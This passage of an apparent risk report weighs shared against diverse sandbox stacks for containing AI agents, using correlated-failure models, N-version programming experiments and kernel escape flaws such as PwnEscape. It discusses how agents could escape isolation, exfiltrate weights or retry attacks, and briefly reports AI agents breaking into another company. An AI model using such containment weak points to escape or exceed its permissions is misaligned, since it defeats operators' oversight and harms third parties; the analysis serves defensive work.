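| At least six have one | 5% | 0.25% | About 0.0003% |
| All ten have one | 5% | 0.25% | About one in ten trillion |
| Expected number of breaches | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If ten operators run independent stacks, each with a 5% chance of a breach per year, the chance that all ten get through a year safely is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one breach is about 40%. The average wait for the first breach anywhere falls from 20 years with one shared stack to about two and a half years with ten independent ones.

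Two stacks are the worst choice if a catastrophe takes three breaches. A failure in either stack still breaches five operators, which is enough to cause the catastrophe, and there are now two stacks that can fail. A second stack helps only if the catastrophe takes more than five breaches.

Each operator's own risk is 5% in every column, so an operator that cares only about itself has no reason to prefer one arrangement over another. The differences matter to insurers, governments and others who bear the combined result.

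The most important assumption is that all the stacks are equally good. If ten smaller teams maintain their stacks less well and each stack's yearly risk doubles to 10%, the chance of at least one breach rises to 65% and the expected number of breaches to one a year. The chance that all ten fail is still only one in ten billion. Variety therefore makes the worst outcome very unlikely even when the individual stacks are mediocre, but it leads to more breaches. For ten separate stacks to match the shared stack's 5% chance of any breach, each would need a yearly risk of about 0.5%, a tenth of the shared stack's.

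However, attackers may raise the risk of a shared isolation stack above 5%. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, models large groups of AI agents that depend on one underlying model. It finds that such a group becomes a more attractive target as it grows, if the attacker's reward rises with the number of agents and the cost of the attack does not. A shared isolation stack could attract extra attention for the same reason.

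The figure of one in ten trillion also holds only if the ten stacks are completely independent. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* points out that different products can share flaws. If a single flaw common to all ten stacks had even a 0.1% chance of causing breaches everywhere, the chance of ten breaches would be about 0.1%, or ten billion times higher than in the table. If operators on a shared stack can install a fix after the first breach and before anyone attacks the rest, the table overstates every figure for that stack except the first.

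### When the damage adds up

Suppose ten breaches do ten times as much harm as one, which is roughly true of leaked customer records or lost working days. The average yearly damage is then the same in all three arrangements, and variety only makes bad years less extreme. That still helps anyone who could survive one breach a year but not ten at once.

Insurers are in this position, which is why much of the research on shared failures concerns insurance. In *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, Böhme and Kataria (2006) distinguished correlated failures among systems inside one firm from correlated failures across firms. A dishonest employee can damage many systems at one employer but rarely affects other companies, whereas a worm that exploits Windows can damage many systems at many companies. Correlation inside a firm affects whether it wants insurance, and correlation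 across firms affects the premium insurers have to charge. The evidence for correlation had been mostly anecdotal, so Böhme and Kataria made rough estimates using data from honeynets, which are networks of decoy machines that record attacks.

The same distinction between correlated failures within one company and across companies applies to AI isolation. A stolen administrator's password could open all of one company's sandboxes and leave other companies unharmed. A flaw in KVM could open all the sandboxes at every company that relies on it. If companies ran different hypervisors from one another, breaches would be less correlated across companies but not within each one.

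*Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) applies similar reasoning to cloud providers. Its model has a normal regime, in which customers suffer interruptions independently, and a stressed regime, in which one provider fails and all its customers lose money together. Lopez and Nkameni advise insurers to balance their customers across providers, much as insurers avoid covering too many houses in one flood-prone area. The model adds up customers' losses, so it suits damage measurable in money. They acknowledge that few cyber catastrophes have hit large numbers of policyholders together, apart from worldwide attacks such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. Estimates of the worst years therefore rest more on models than on experience.

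A shared provider can still be worth having if it is resilient enough. *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks* (2021), by the European markets regulator ESMA, used a simple model, calibrated with data on operational failures, to compare financial firms that run their own systems with firms that share a cloud provider. ESMA concluded that sharing a provider would make the financial system safer only if the provider were significantly more resilient than the individual firms. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, explained that in-house systems are individually more fragile but differ from one another, which provides some "herd immunity".

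### Why simultaneous breaches can cost more

Ten breaches at once may do more than ten times the damage of one, because the same people have to repair them all. Suppose a repair team can restore one system a day. If ten systems fail at widely separated times, each is down for one day, for a total of ten days of downtime. If all ten fail together, the first is down for one day, the second for two, and so on up to ten, for a total of 55.

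Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, built this kind of queue into a model of one firm's network. Their working paper, *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, reports that expected losses are higher when every machine runs the same software, so even a firm that is indifferent to risk should consider a second product. In insurance and investment, by contrast, diversification normally doesn't improve the average outcome, so it appeals only to people who dislike risk.

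The model also allows for attacks that work on both products. Suppose each product faces ten attacks a year, two of which would also work on the other product. A firm that runs only one product faces ten attacks, and a firm that runs both faces 18. Diversity nearly doubles the number of attacks that can succeed somewhere, but 16 of the 18 can damage only the machines running the one product they work on.

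Chen and colleagues proved that a mixture of two products gives a less risky distribution of losses than either product alone, provided that attackers target the two at comparable rates. If one product is much worse, the firm should avoid it. The proof covers only lost availability, which ends when somebody repairs the machine, so it does not apply to an agent that has already left with the data.

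### A model of 256 AI agents

Nagaraj and Lee estimated how much a shared AI model adds to the losses a financial institution should prepare for. In their simulation, agents handle customers' accounts, and an attack can make an agent more likely to act harmfully and make the damage larger and harder to reverse. They calculated how much money the institution would need to hold per agent to cover recoverable losses in all but about the worst 1% of outcomes.

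| Group of agents | Reserve needed for each agent |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | $2,245 |
| 256 agents on a shared base model | $782 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |

The expected loss was only $59 per agent. With 256 independent agents, good and bad results largely cancel out, so the reserve falls towards that figure. When the agents share a base model, attacks tend to succeed against many of them at once, and the reserve is about five times as high.

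In Nagaraj and Lee's figures, going from one agent to 256 cuts the reserve by $2,092 if the agents are independent and by $1,463, or about 70% as much, if they share a model. Their claim that a group on one model earns essentially no benefit from diversification is therefore stronger than their numbers support. The shared model does set a floor on the reserve, so adding still more agents barely lowers it.

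The parameters are illustrative, so the factor of five is not a measurement. It also concerns shared models, not shared isolation software. The simulation would treat 256 agents with unrelated models as independent even if all of them ran on one Linux kernel. Conversely, moving copies of one model onto different hypervisors would not remove the common weakness Nagaraj and Lee had in mind, that an attack which misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others.

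Commercial insurers have the same worry about AI providers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss at one customer but cannot easily price correlated losses from a failure at an AI provider. Insurers can relate a hurricane's physical strength to the damage it causes, but they have no comparable measure for a fault in a widely used model.

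### When one breach is enough

Some harms do not grow much with the number of breaches. If an agent sent a highly capable model's weights to a criminal group, a second group stealing a similar model would add less harm than the first. The same could be true of an agent that escaped, copied itself to outside machines and could no longer be stopped. For such harms, the relevant row of the table is the top one, where one shared stack is eight times as safe as ten separate ones.

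Nagaraj and Lee argue that a bank can hold reserves against losses it can later make good, but reserves cannot recover stolen data. They also show that small risks add up quickly over many sessions. In their simulation, human review of the agents' actions still left a 0.066% chance per session of an irreversible payment, typically of about $80,000. At a million sessions a year, that comes to about 660 such payments.

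When one breach is enough, the worst stack accounts for most of the total risk. Suppose nine operators have stacks with a 1% yearly risk of a breach, and the tenth has one with a 20% risk. The expected number of breaches is 0.29, well below the 0.5 in the table, yet the chance of at least one is 27%. Making the nine good stacks perfect would lower that chance only to 20%, while bringing the tenth up to their current standard would lower it to under 10%.

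*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, compares a city wall whose strength depends on everyone's combined effort with one that is only as good as its lowest point. As more people take part, the first wall tends to become more reliable and the second less reliable. A shared isolation stack resembles the first wall, because any operator's repair protects every operator. Ten separate stacks resemble the second if a breach at any one of them is a disaster.

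Both walls have a problem with incentives. Where protection depends on everyone's combined effort, Varian found that the participant with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others rely on it. This fits the history of OpenSSL and Log4j, which many companies used on the assumption that someone else had checked the code. Where protection depends on the lowest point, the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level, and nobody has a reason to do better. Varian concluded that making the responsible party pay for every failure does not generally solve the second problem, but that requiring a minimum level of care can, if only those who fall short of it are liable. For AI operators, that would mean a common standard for isolation, which need not require common software.

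### How likely one escape is to become a catastrophe

Running ten independent stacks is much more dangerous than sharing one only if a single escape is very likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each escaped agent has a 1% chance of causing one, independently of the others. A breach of a shared stack releases all ten agents, and the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 9.6%. With a 5% chance of a breach each year, the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.48%. On ten independent stacks it is almost the same, at 0.50%. If each escaped agent instead has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the annual risk is 3.3% on the shared stack and 4.9% on the independent ones.

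Simultaneous escapes may also be harder to contain than separate ones, for the same reason that simultaneous failures take longer to repair. If handling ten escapes at once doubles the chance that each causes a catastrophe, from 1% to 2%, the yearly risk of catastrophe on the shared stack rises to 0.91%, nearly twice that of ten separate stacks. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, and fairly small changes in them change which arrangement is riskier.

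An escape at one operator can also lead to a breach at another. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) separates "systematic" risks, which come from a common weakness such as shared software, from "systemic" risks, which spread by contagion. The table covers only systematic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the harm spread from one company to another. The break-in depended on the agents finding some way into Hugging Face, not on the two companies using the same sandbox. The more easily an escaped agent can break into other companies, the more weight the first breach deserves.

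The number of operators to count also depends on the harm. Customer data can leak from any of the ten, but perhaps only three run models capable enough for one escape to be catastrophic. If those three have separate stacks, the chance of at least one such escape is about 14% a year, compared with 5% if they share a stack. The other seven operators' choice of stack would not affect that risk, as long as their agents could not reach the three.

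## Whether different implementations fail together

The ten-operator calculation treated flaws in separately written isolation stacks as unrelated. If programmers who work apart tend to make the same mistakes, ten different stacks give less protection than the calculation suggests. Researchers have studied this since the 1980s, at first to make aircraft, railways and nuclear plants safer.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

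In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The versions run on the same input, and the system accepts the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs disagreed. Engineers who calculated the benefits generally assumed that the versions would fail independently.

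Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to read a set of radar points, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests.

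They then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such inputs if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

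The shared mistakes all involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching does not explain them. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not attribute the mistakes to the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others, so experience did little to prevent them.

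The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might not extend to other software. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately.

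Diversity still improved average reliability in the experiment. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some single programs were more reliable than some of the groups.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) had already explained how programs can fail together even when their programmers have no contact. It started from the fact that some inputs are harder to handle than others. For each input, it defined the proportion of all possible programmers whose programs would get that input wrong, which later authors call the input's difficulty.

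Suppose a program receives two inputs equally often, an easy one that 1% of programs get wrong and a hard one that 19% get wrong. The average failure rate is 10%, so if two programs failed independently, both would fail 1% of the time.

The chance that two separately written programs both fail is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, on the easy input and 19% × 19%, or 3.61%, on the hard one. Averaging these gives the real figure, 1.81%, which is almost twice what it would be if the failures were independent. This happens even though the programmers did not influence each other, because when one program fails, the input was probably the hard one, and the other program is then more likely to fail too.

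Eckhardt and Lee proved the general rule:

chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. Here each input is 9 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.09², or 0.81%, and 1% + 0.81% = 1.81%. The variance is zero if all inputs are equally difficult and positive otherwise. In real problems, inputs are hardly ever equally difficult, so we should normally expect separately written programs to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

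Even a few hard inputs can greatly reduce the benefit of a majority vote. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, all programmers get the same 99% or so of inputs right, and no more than 10% of programmers fail on any other input. A majority vote among five programs is then about a hundred times less likely to fail than a single program, but a calculation that assumes independence gives an improvement of more than 100,000 times. If more than half of all programmers would fail on an input, adding programs to the vote makes failure on that input more likely.

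Littlewood and Miller (1989) offered a partial solution in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Eckhardt and Lee had assumed that all teams find the same inputs difficult, but teams that use different methods may find different inputs difficult. Suppose a second method reverses the difficulties in the example, so that 19% of its programs fail on the first input and 1% on the second.

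| | First input | Second input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program written by method A fails | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| A program written by method B fails | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| Two method A programs both fail | 0.01% | 3.61% | 1.81% |
| One program of each kind fails | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.19% |

When the methods differ, covariance takes the place of variance:

chance that both fail = (average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

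Covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example it is −0.81%, so the chance that both fail is 1% − 0.81% = 0.19%, about a fifth of the 1% expected if they failed independently.

Littlewood and Miller showed that diverse programs can, in theory, do better than programs that fail independently. Littlewood and his co-authors wrote in 2001 that it "remains moot" whether this is useful in practice, because nobody could justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. They still expected two different methods to do better than one method used twice, provided both are equally good. If the second method is much worse, its additional failures can outweigh the benefit of using different methods.

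Both formulas describe averages over programs that might be written, so they cannot be used to certify a particular pair. Testing the pair is not enough either for extremely reliable software. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at that level of reliability.

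### Forty-eight versions written by AI agents

The drawback of N-version programming was that several versions cost several times as much as one. AI has made them much cheaper, and according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many implementations of one specification. An AI company could now have its agents write a second virtual machine monitor or network gateway, which raises the question of whether programs written by different models fail independently.

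In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, using AI agents to write the programs. They gave the original anti-missile specification to five coding tools running 23 models, and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs, and 27 never failed.

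Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently. This comparison understates how strongly the failures were related, because most of the expected joint failures come from one poor program that failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined. Without that program, about 31 joint failures would be expected, but at least 419 would remain.

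Changing the programming language or the coding tool did not reliably prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many agents made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs gave the wrong answer.

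Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification. Their evidence fits this for some of the smaller groups of failures, where the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. But the circle mistake looks more like a misunderstanding of geometry, and they describe it elsewhere as a programming error. A clearer specification would remove the ambiguity but might not stop agents from using the wrong circle.

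The researchers also tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, with the majority deciding. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. Of these groups, 11,844 never failed.

These results are good, but less impressive than they first appear. Without the one poor program, the average for single programs would have been about 173, so most of the drop probably comes from outvoting it. In 10,296 of the groups, at least two programs never failed by themselves, so those two would always win the vote. The other 7,000 groups are a better test of diversity, because each had at least two programs with flaws. Of these, 1,548 (22%) never failed. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

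The models in the experiment came from several companies, but they probably learned from much of the same public code. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that choosing a different vendor removes only some of what two models have in common. In an analysis he cites of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same mistakes. He recommends measuring how often two systems fail together instead of assuming they are independent because different vendors made them. A company that has one model write its sandbox and another check it would have good reason to measure how often the two fail together.

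### Flaws shared between operating systems

Knight and Leveson's program was tiny compared with an operating system. For *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2013), Garcia, Bessani and colleagues went through 18 years of reports in the US National Vulnerability Database, covering 11 operating systems from the Windows, Linux, Solaris and BSD families. They counted how many flaws affected more than one system.

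The number was low for several combinations. The researchers concluded that choosing operating systems carefully could greatly reduce shared vulnerabilities, or even avoid them. They also cited an earlier study of bug reports for four database servers, which found only a few bugs that affected more than one server and none that made more than two fail together.

Garcia and colleagues considered critical services that run on several machines and keep working correctly if an attacker takes over only a few of them. They assumed that operators would install every available patch, which leaves zero-days as the main danger. If the machines have no flaws in common, an attacker needs a new zero-day for each, and the maintainers may patch the first before the attacker finds the last.

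This is the best field evidence for diversity, but it has limits that the researchers acknowledged. The database contains only reported flaws. It does not record how often attackers used them, or whether one attack would work on every system listed. The researchers assumed that it would, which if anything overstates the danger of a shared flaw. The data also end in 2011, before most of today's isolation software existed.

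Products with different names can share code. Much of the early code in Cloud Hypervisor, one of the four virtual machine monitors that Kata Containers supports, came from Firecracker and from crosvm, a monitor that Google wrote for ChromeOS. Firecracker began as a version of crosvm. A flaw in the shared code could affect both Cloud Hypervisor and Firecracker, even though their maintainers now work separately.

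### Ethereum's several clients

The Ethereum blockchain is one of the few large systems that deliberately runs several implementations of the same software. The computers that maintain its shared record of transactions each run an execution client, the program that processes those transactions. Separate teams write the clients, which include Geth, Nethermind, Besu, Erigon and Reth. If one client has a bug, computers running the others should reject its mistakes.

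On 24 February 2025, developers activated an upgrade called Pectra on Holesky, a public test network. Geth, Nethermind and Besu then accepted an invalid block of transactions, as Seri-Levi explained in *The Pectra Holesky Incident*. Erigon and Reth rejected it, and the network split in two.

The three clients lacked the correct address for the deposit contract, the account through which people become validators, who vote on new blocks. Some clients had a blank address and others had the address from Ethereum's main network, according to EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident*. Despite these different errors, all three accepted the same invalid block.

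The teams had not copied the error from one another. Tim Beiko of the Ethereum Foundation pointed out, in a post that ForkLog republished, that execution clients had never needed to know this address before the upgrade. Each test network also had its own address, so a team could not safely reuse a value from elsewhere. Five teams had to handle what Eckhardt and Lee would call a difficult input, a new and easily forgotten detail, and three of them missed it.

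Developers fixed the clients quickly, but the network took much longer to recover. Ethereum treats a block as final only when validators with two-thirds of the staked ether have voted for it. EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block* (2025) reports that so many validators had followed the invalid block that the rest could not easily build a stable chain. An operator that used Geth with Nethermind as a spare would have had the same problem on both, but could have switched to a correctly working client if the spare had been Erigon or Reth.

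A second test network, Sepolia, had trouble with the same upgrade on 5 March. Its deposit contract sent a type of message the clients did not expect, and many of them could no longer include transactions in blocks. A fix restored normal service that afternoon, and Beiko wrote in *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update* (2025) that the problem could not occur on the main network. In *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap*, Van der Wijden (2025) linked the failure to the logic of EIP-6110, the specification all the client teams were following.

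Having several clients also helped developers find a bug that week, because they could compare one client's results with another's. On 27 February somebody reported that Geth and Nethermind gave different results for one cryptographic calculation. Nethermind passed all three test cases in the report, but Geth passed only the first (*BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue*, 2025).

Sandbox developers can use the same technique. gVisor and Linux should respond to a system call in the same way, so any unexpected difference is worth investigating. This method cannot find a mistake that both have made, just as comparing two of the agents' programs that chose the wrong circle would not have revealed the error.

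### KeyTrap, a flaw in the standard

The DNSSEC standard adds digital signatures to the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. In February 2024, researchers at ATHENE, a German cybersecurity research centre, disclosed KeyTrap, a flaw in the standard. A malicious reply could keep a DNS server so busy checking signatures that it stopped answering other requests, in some cases for up to 16 hours.

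BIND, Unbound, PowerDNS and Knot are separately developed DNS servers, but all of them were vulnerable because they followed the same standard. It called for servers to keep trying combinations of keys and signatures until one worked, and set no firm limit on how many to try. The delay varied greatly between programs, so the implementation affected how much harm the flaw did, but choosing a different server did not avoid it. The developers had to add their own limits.

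KeyTrap supports Birman and Schneider's description of successful standards as monocultures. It also shows that counts of shared programming errors can understate the risk because they leave out flaws in the standard itself. A DNS server that did not check DNSSEC signatures was safe from KeyTrap, but its users lacked the protection those signatures provide.

Virtio is another common standard in isolation software, alongside the Linux system-call interface. Most virtual machine monitors for Linux offer their guests devices that follow it, so an unsafe requirement in virtio could affect all of those monitors.

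### What carries over to AI isolation

Most of the experiments measured how well programs work when they vote on an answer. Voting is useful for an anti-missile program because a wrong answer does no harm if the other programs outvote it. But once an agent escapes a sandbox, two other sandboxes that would have held it cannot bring it back. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) noted that voting is comparatively rare in security.

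The experiment with AI agents can still illustrate the choice between one stack and several if we leave out the votes. Suppose three operators depend on programs chosen at random from the 48, and an attacker can breach any of the 21 programs that failed at least once in the million tests.

| | All three run the same program | Each runs a different program |
|---|---|---|
| At least one operator is vulnerable | 44% | 83% |
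| All three are vulnerable | 44% | 7.7% |

The pattern matches the ten-operator calculation. The anti-missile program is not a sandbox, so the percentages are not evidence about real isolation stacks. But they come from programs that agents wrote rather than from an assumption that flaws are unrelated.

In the same data, at least 154 of the 210 pairs in which both programs had flaws shared a failing input. An attacker who knew all the failing inputs for one flawed program would therefore have at least a 31% chance that one of them also worked on another program chosen at random. Diversity would usually have protected the operator of that second program, mostly because the program had no known flaw and only occasionally because it had a different one.

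The experiments also differ in a second way: Knight and Leveson, like Ron and colleagues, drew their inputs at random, whereas an attacker chooses them. In the two-input example, an attacker would always send the hard input, so two programs written by method A would both fail 3.61% of the time instead of 1.81%. A sandbox operator can therefore take little reassurance from the drop in average failures from 387.44 to 130.99, and needs to know whether any input defeats both products and how much work it would take to find one.

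Littlewood and Strigini nevertheless argued that the covariance formula applies to security. Defenders do not know which attack will come next, so they still have to reason about probabilities. They can also estimate how well each product resists a particular category of attack, even if not for every possible input. Littlewood and Strigini recommended measuring each category separately, because any overall average depends on the mix of attacks, which attackers control. They suggested choosing defences whose weaknesses fall in different categories.

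By that standard, gVisor and Kata Containers are a better pair than two of Kata's virtual machine monitors. A mistake in handling an obscure system call could be serious in gVisor, which answers such calls itself. It would matter less in Kata, where the call goes to a guest kernel that the designers already assume an attacker will control. Conversely, a mistake in emulating a virtual disk could let a program out of a Kata microVM, but gVisor usually runs without a virtual machine monitor to emulate one. The two products probably differ in which attacks are hard for them to stop, so Littlewood and Miller's covariance could be low or even negative. This is an inference from how the products work, and confirming it would require testing both against the same categories of attack.

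Monitors such as QEMU and Firecracker differ less. QEMU is written in C and Firecracker in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, so some of QEMU's flaws are unlikely to appear in Firecracker. But both must emulate similar devices, and their programmers may misunderstand the same part of the virtio standard. They also share KVM.

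## Whether stacked layers fail together

Separately written programs can share flaws, and layers within one company can also share a kernel, a credential or an administrator. Reliability engineers have a simple formula for how much such sharing weakens protection. Nobody has measured the formula's input for isolation software, but several kernel flaws and one large incident in 2026 show which layers tend to fail together.

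### The beta-factor model

Engineers use the beta-factor model for redundant equipment, such as a power plant's spare pumps. It divides each pump's failures into those with a cause that affects only that pump, such as a worn bearing, and those with a cause that disables all the pumps at once, such as a flood in the pump room. Beta (β) is the share with a common cause.

If each of two layers fails with probability *p*, then:

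chance that both fail ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term is the probability that a common cause defeats both layers, and the second is the probability that two separate failures coincide. With *p* = 1% and β = 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.9% squared, or 0.0081%. The total is about 0.11%, the same as in the earlier example of two defences that share a tenth of their failures.

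| β | Chance that two layers both fail | Chance that three layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | About 0.02% | About 0.01% |
| 10% | About 0.11% | About 0.10% |
| 50% | About 0.50% | About 0.50% |

The last column assumes that the common cause defeats all three layers. If failures are independent, a third layer makes a breach a hundred times less likely. At β = 10%, it lowers the risk by only about 7%, and adding more layers cannot bring the risk below β*p*, which is 0.1%. Removing something the layers share lowers the risk much more. For example, if the operator halves β to 5% by giving each layer its own credential, the chance that two layers both fail drops to about 0.06%.

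A small β matters most when the layers are reliable. If each layer fails once in 10,000 attempts, two independent layers fail together once in 100 million. With a β of 1%, they fail together about once in a million, a hundred times as often.

### Why β is unknown, and why an attacker can raise it

A power company can estimate β for its pumps from maintenance records by counting all failures and those that disabled several pumps together. Isolation software has no comparable records. Companies seldom publish the failure of one layer if the next layer stopped the attack. Public databases list the flaws that maintainers fixed, but not how often a layer failed in use or whether another layer would have stopped the same attack.

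Even good records from one company might not help another. Two operators with the same microVM and gateway have different values of β if only one of them uses the same administrator password for both layers. β also changes with every update to the software or its settings.

β can be much higher for attacks than for accidents. Suppose a layer has ten flaws, one of which also defeats the layer behind it. If accidents trigger all ten equally often, β is 10%. An attacker who knows all ten can use the one that defeats both layers every time, so β is effectively 100%. An attacker who does not know the flaws in advance still has good reason to concentrate on what the layers share.

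The other term of the formula is also unreliable against an attacker. It treats the second layer's failure as a coincidence, but an agent that has defeated the first layer can keep attacking the second until somebody stops it. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a sound layer blocks all of them and a flawed one may fail repeatedly. Still, a failure rate per attempt means little without a limit on the number of attempts, which monitoring and automatic shutdown can provide.

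### Flaws in a kernel that containers share

A kernel flaw is a natural test of layered defences because it reaches many operators with different defences on the same day. On 29 April 2026, the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that gives programs access to encryption functions. It affected essentially every Linux system shipped since 2017. An ordinary program could use it to take control of a machine, and a program in one container could affect other containers on the same host. The kernel's maintainers have fixed it. In May, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added it to a list of flaws that attackers have used.

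A day after the disclosure, the sandbox supplier E2B announced in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (Srnka, 2026) that its customers were safe for two reasons. Each sandbox has its own kernel inside a Firecracker microVM, so an attacker who took over that kernel would need another flaw to reach the host. E2B also builds its guest kernels without the faulty component, because agents do not need it.

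The second reason makes E2B's experience weak evidence about microVMs. If a guest kernel lacks the faulty component, Copy Fail cannot test the boundary around that kernel. The announcement is better evidence for leaving unneeded features out of a kernel, which takes little effort and no additional layer.

Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284), another kernel flaw, also endangered containers. The forum post *Dirty Frag* describes an informal test of the flaw on a Docker container with its system-call filter on. An unprivileged program gained administrator rights in under two seconds and could read some of the host's settings. The filter did not stop the program, because it allowed every system call the program needed. Every container on an affected kernel remains exposed until that kernel is patched. A separate guest kernel should confine an attack of this kind, since control of the guest does not give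 control of the host.

A filter might have been an independent layer against Copy Fail if operators had set it to block the faulty component. Srnka recommends blocking the component even on patched machines, and writes that almost no legitimate program uses it. Red Hat, which sells Linux and Kubernetes products, says blocking it would break encryption libraries. Both could be right about different workloads.

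### Flaws beneath the microVM

A guest kernel does not protect against flaws in the host kernel below it, and at least two such flaws relevant to microVMs came to light in 2026. *Арендовал виртуалку* (Antipov, 2026) describes ITScape, a Linux flaw affecting KVM that had gone unnoticed for two years. It let a customer who rented a virtual machine take control of the physical server.

In October, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) described PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), a flaw in the host kernel's networking code. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai had found it during Vercel's reward programme and reported it privately. There was no sign that anyone had used it in a real attack.

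On Vercel's live service, Yibelo found that code inside a sandbox could repeatedly read small pieces of the host's memory. Vercel confirmed this leak, but said that nobody in the programme had shown they could read a customer's files, secrets or application data. On his own machines, set up to match Vercel's, Yibelo also crashed the host, which would stop every sandbox on it, and ran code on the host with administrator rights. He stressed that this was "not a claim of root command execution in any vendor's production environment".

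The laboratory result is good evidence that the microVM boundary could fail completely on machines set up this way. It does not show that an intruder on Vercel's real servers would have gone undetected or got any further, because a copy of the software may lack the monitoring and network controls around the original.

PwnEscape is a clear example of a common cause of failure, because an intruder with administrator rights on the host could defeat both the microVM and Vercel's firewall. The flaw was in Linux code, not Firecracker's own, and nearly all large clouds use that code to separate their customers, so Vercel described the risk as one to shared infrastructure in general. Better configuration would not have helped, since pwn.ai found no mistakes in Vercel's setup and considered it more secure than the industry standard.

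The official description rates the flaw as critical but classes it as local, meaning an attacker must already be running code in a virtual machine. This requirement hinders outsiders, but an agent running inside a virtual machine already meets it.

According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, the flaw "undercuts defence-in-depth sandboxing". That is true of layers on a single host. A gateway on another machine would probably have stayed secure, even if it ran the same version of Linux, because attackers cannot exploit PwnEscape by sending traffic from outside. An escaped program would then have controlled the host but could have sent data to only a few places.

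Repairs began quickly. Michael Tsirkin, an engineer at Red Hat, wrote a change to the kernel that blocks the flaw, and described it as defence in depth rather than a complete solution. Guyot (2026) reported in *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* that by 19 October hosting companies had begun restarting their servers and Debian, a widely used version of Linux, was publishing fixes.

### How much host kernel code gVisor and Firecracker still use

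In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, the comparison of host kernel code mentioned earlier, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift ran four simple workloads for ten minutes each, exercising the processor, network, memory and file writing. They recorded which lines of the host's Linux kernel ran during each workload and subtracted the activity of an idle machine.

| | Native Linux | Firecracker | Ordinary containers | gVisor |
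|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of host kernel code that ran | 63,163 | 77,392 | 90,595 | 91,161 |
| Share of the kernel's 806,318 lines | 7.8% | 9.6% | 11.2% | 11.3% |
| System calls permitted, of about 350 | All | 36 | All but 44 | 53, or 68 with the host's networking |

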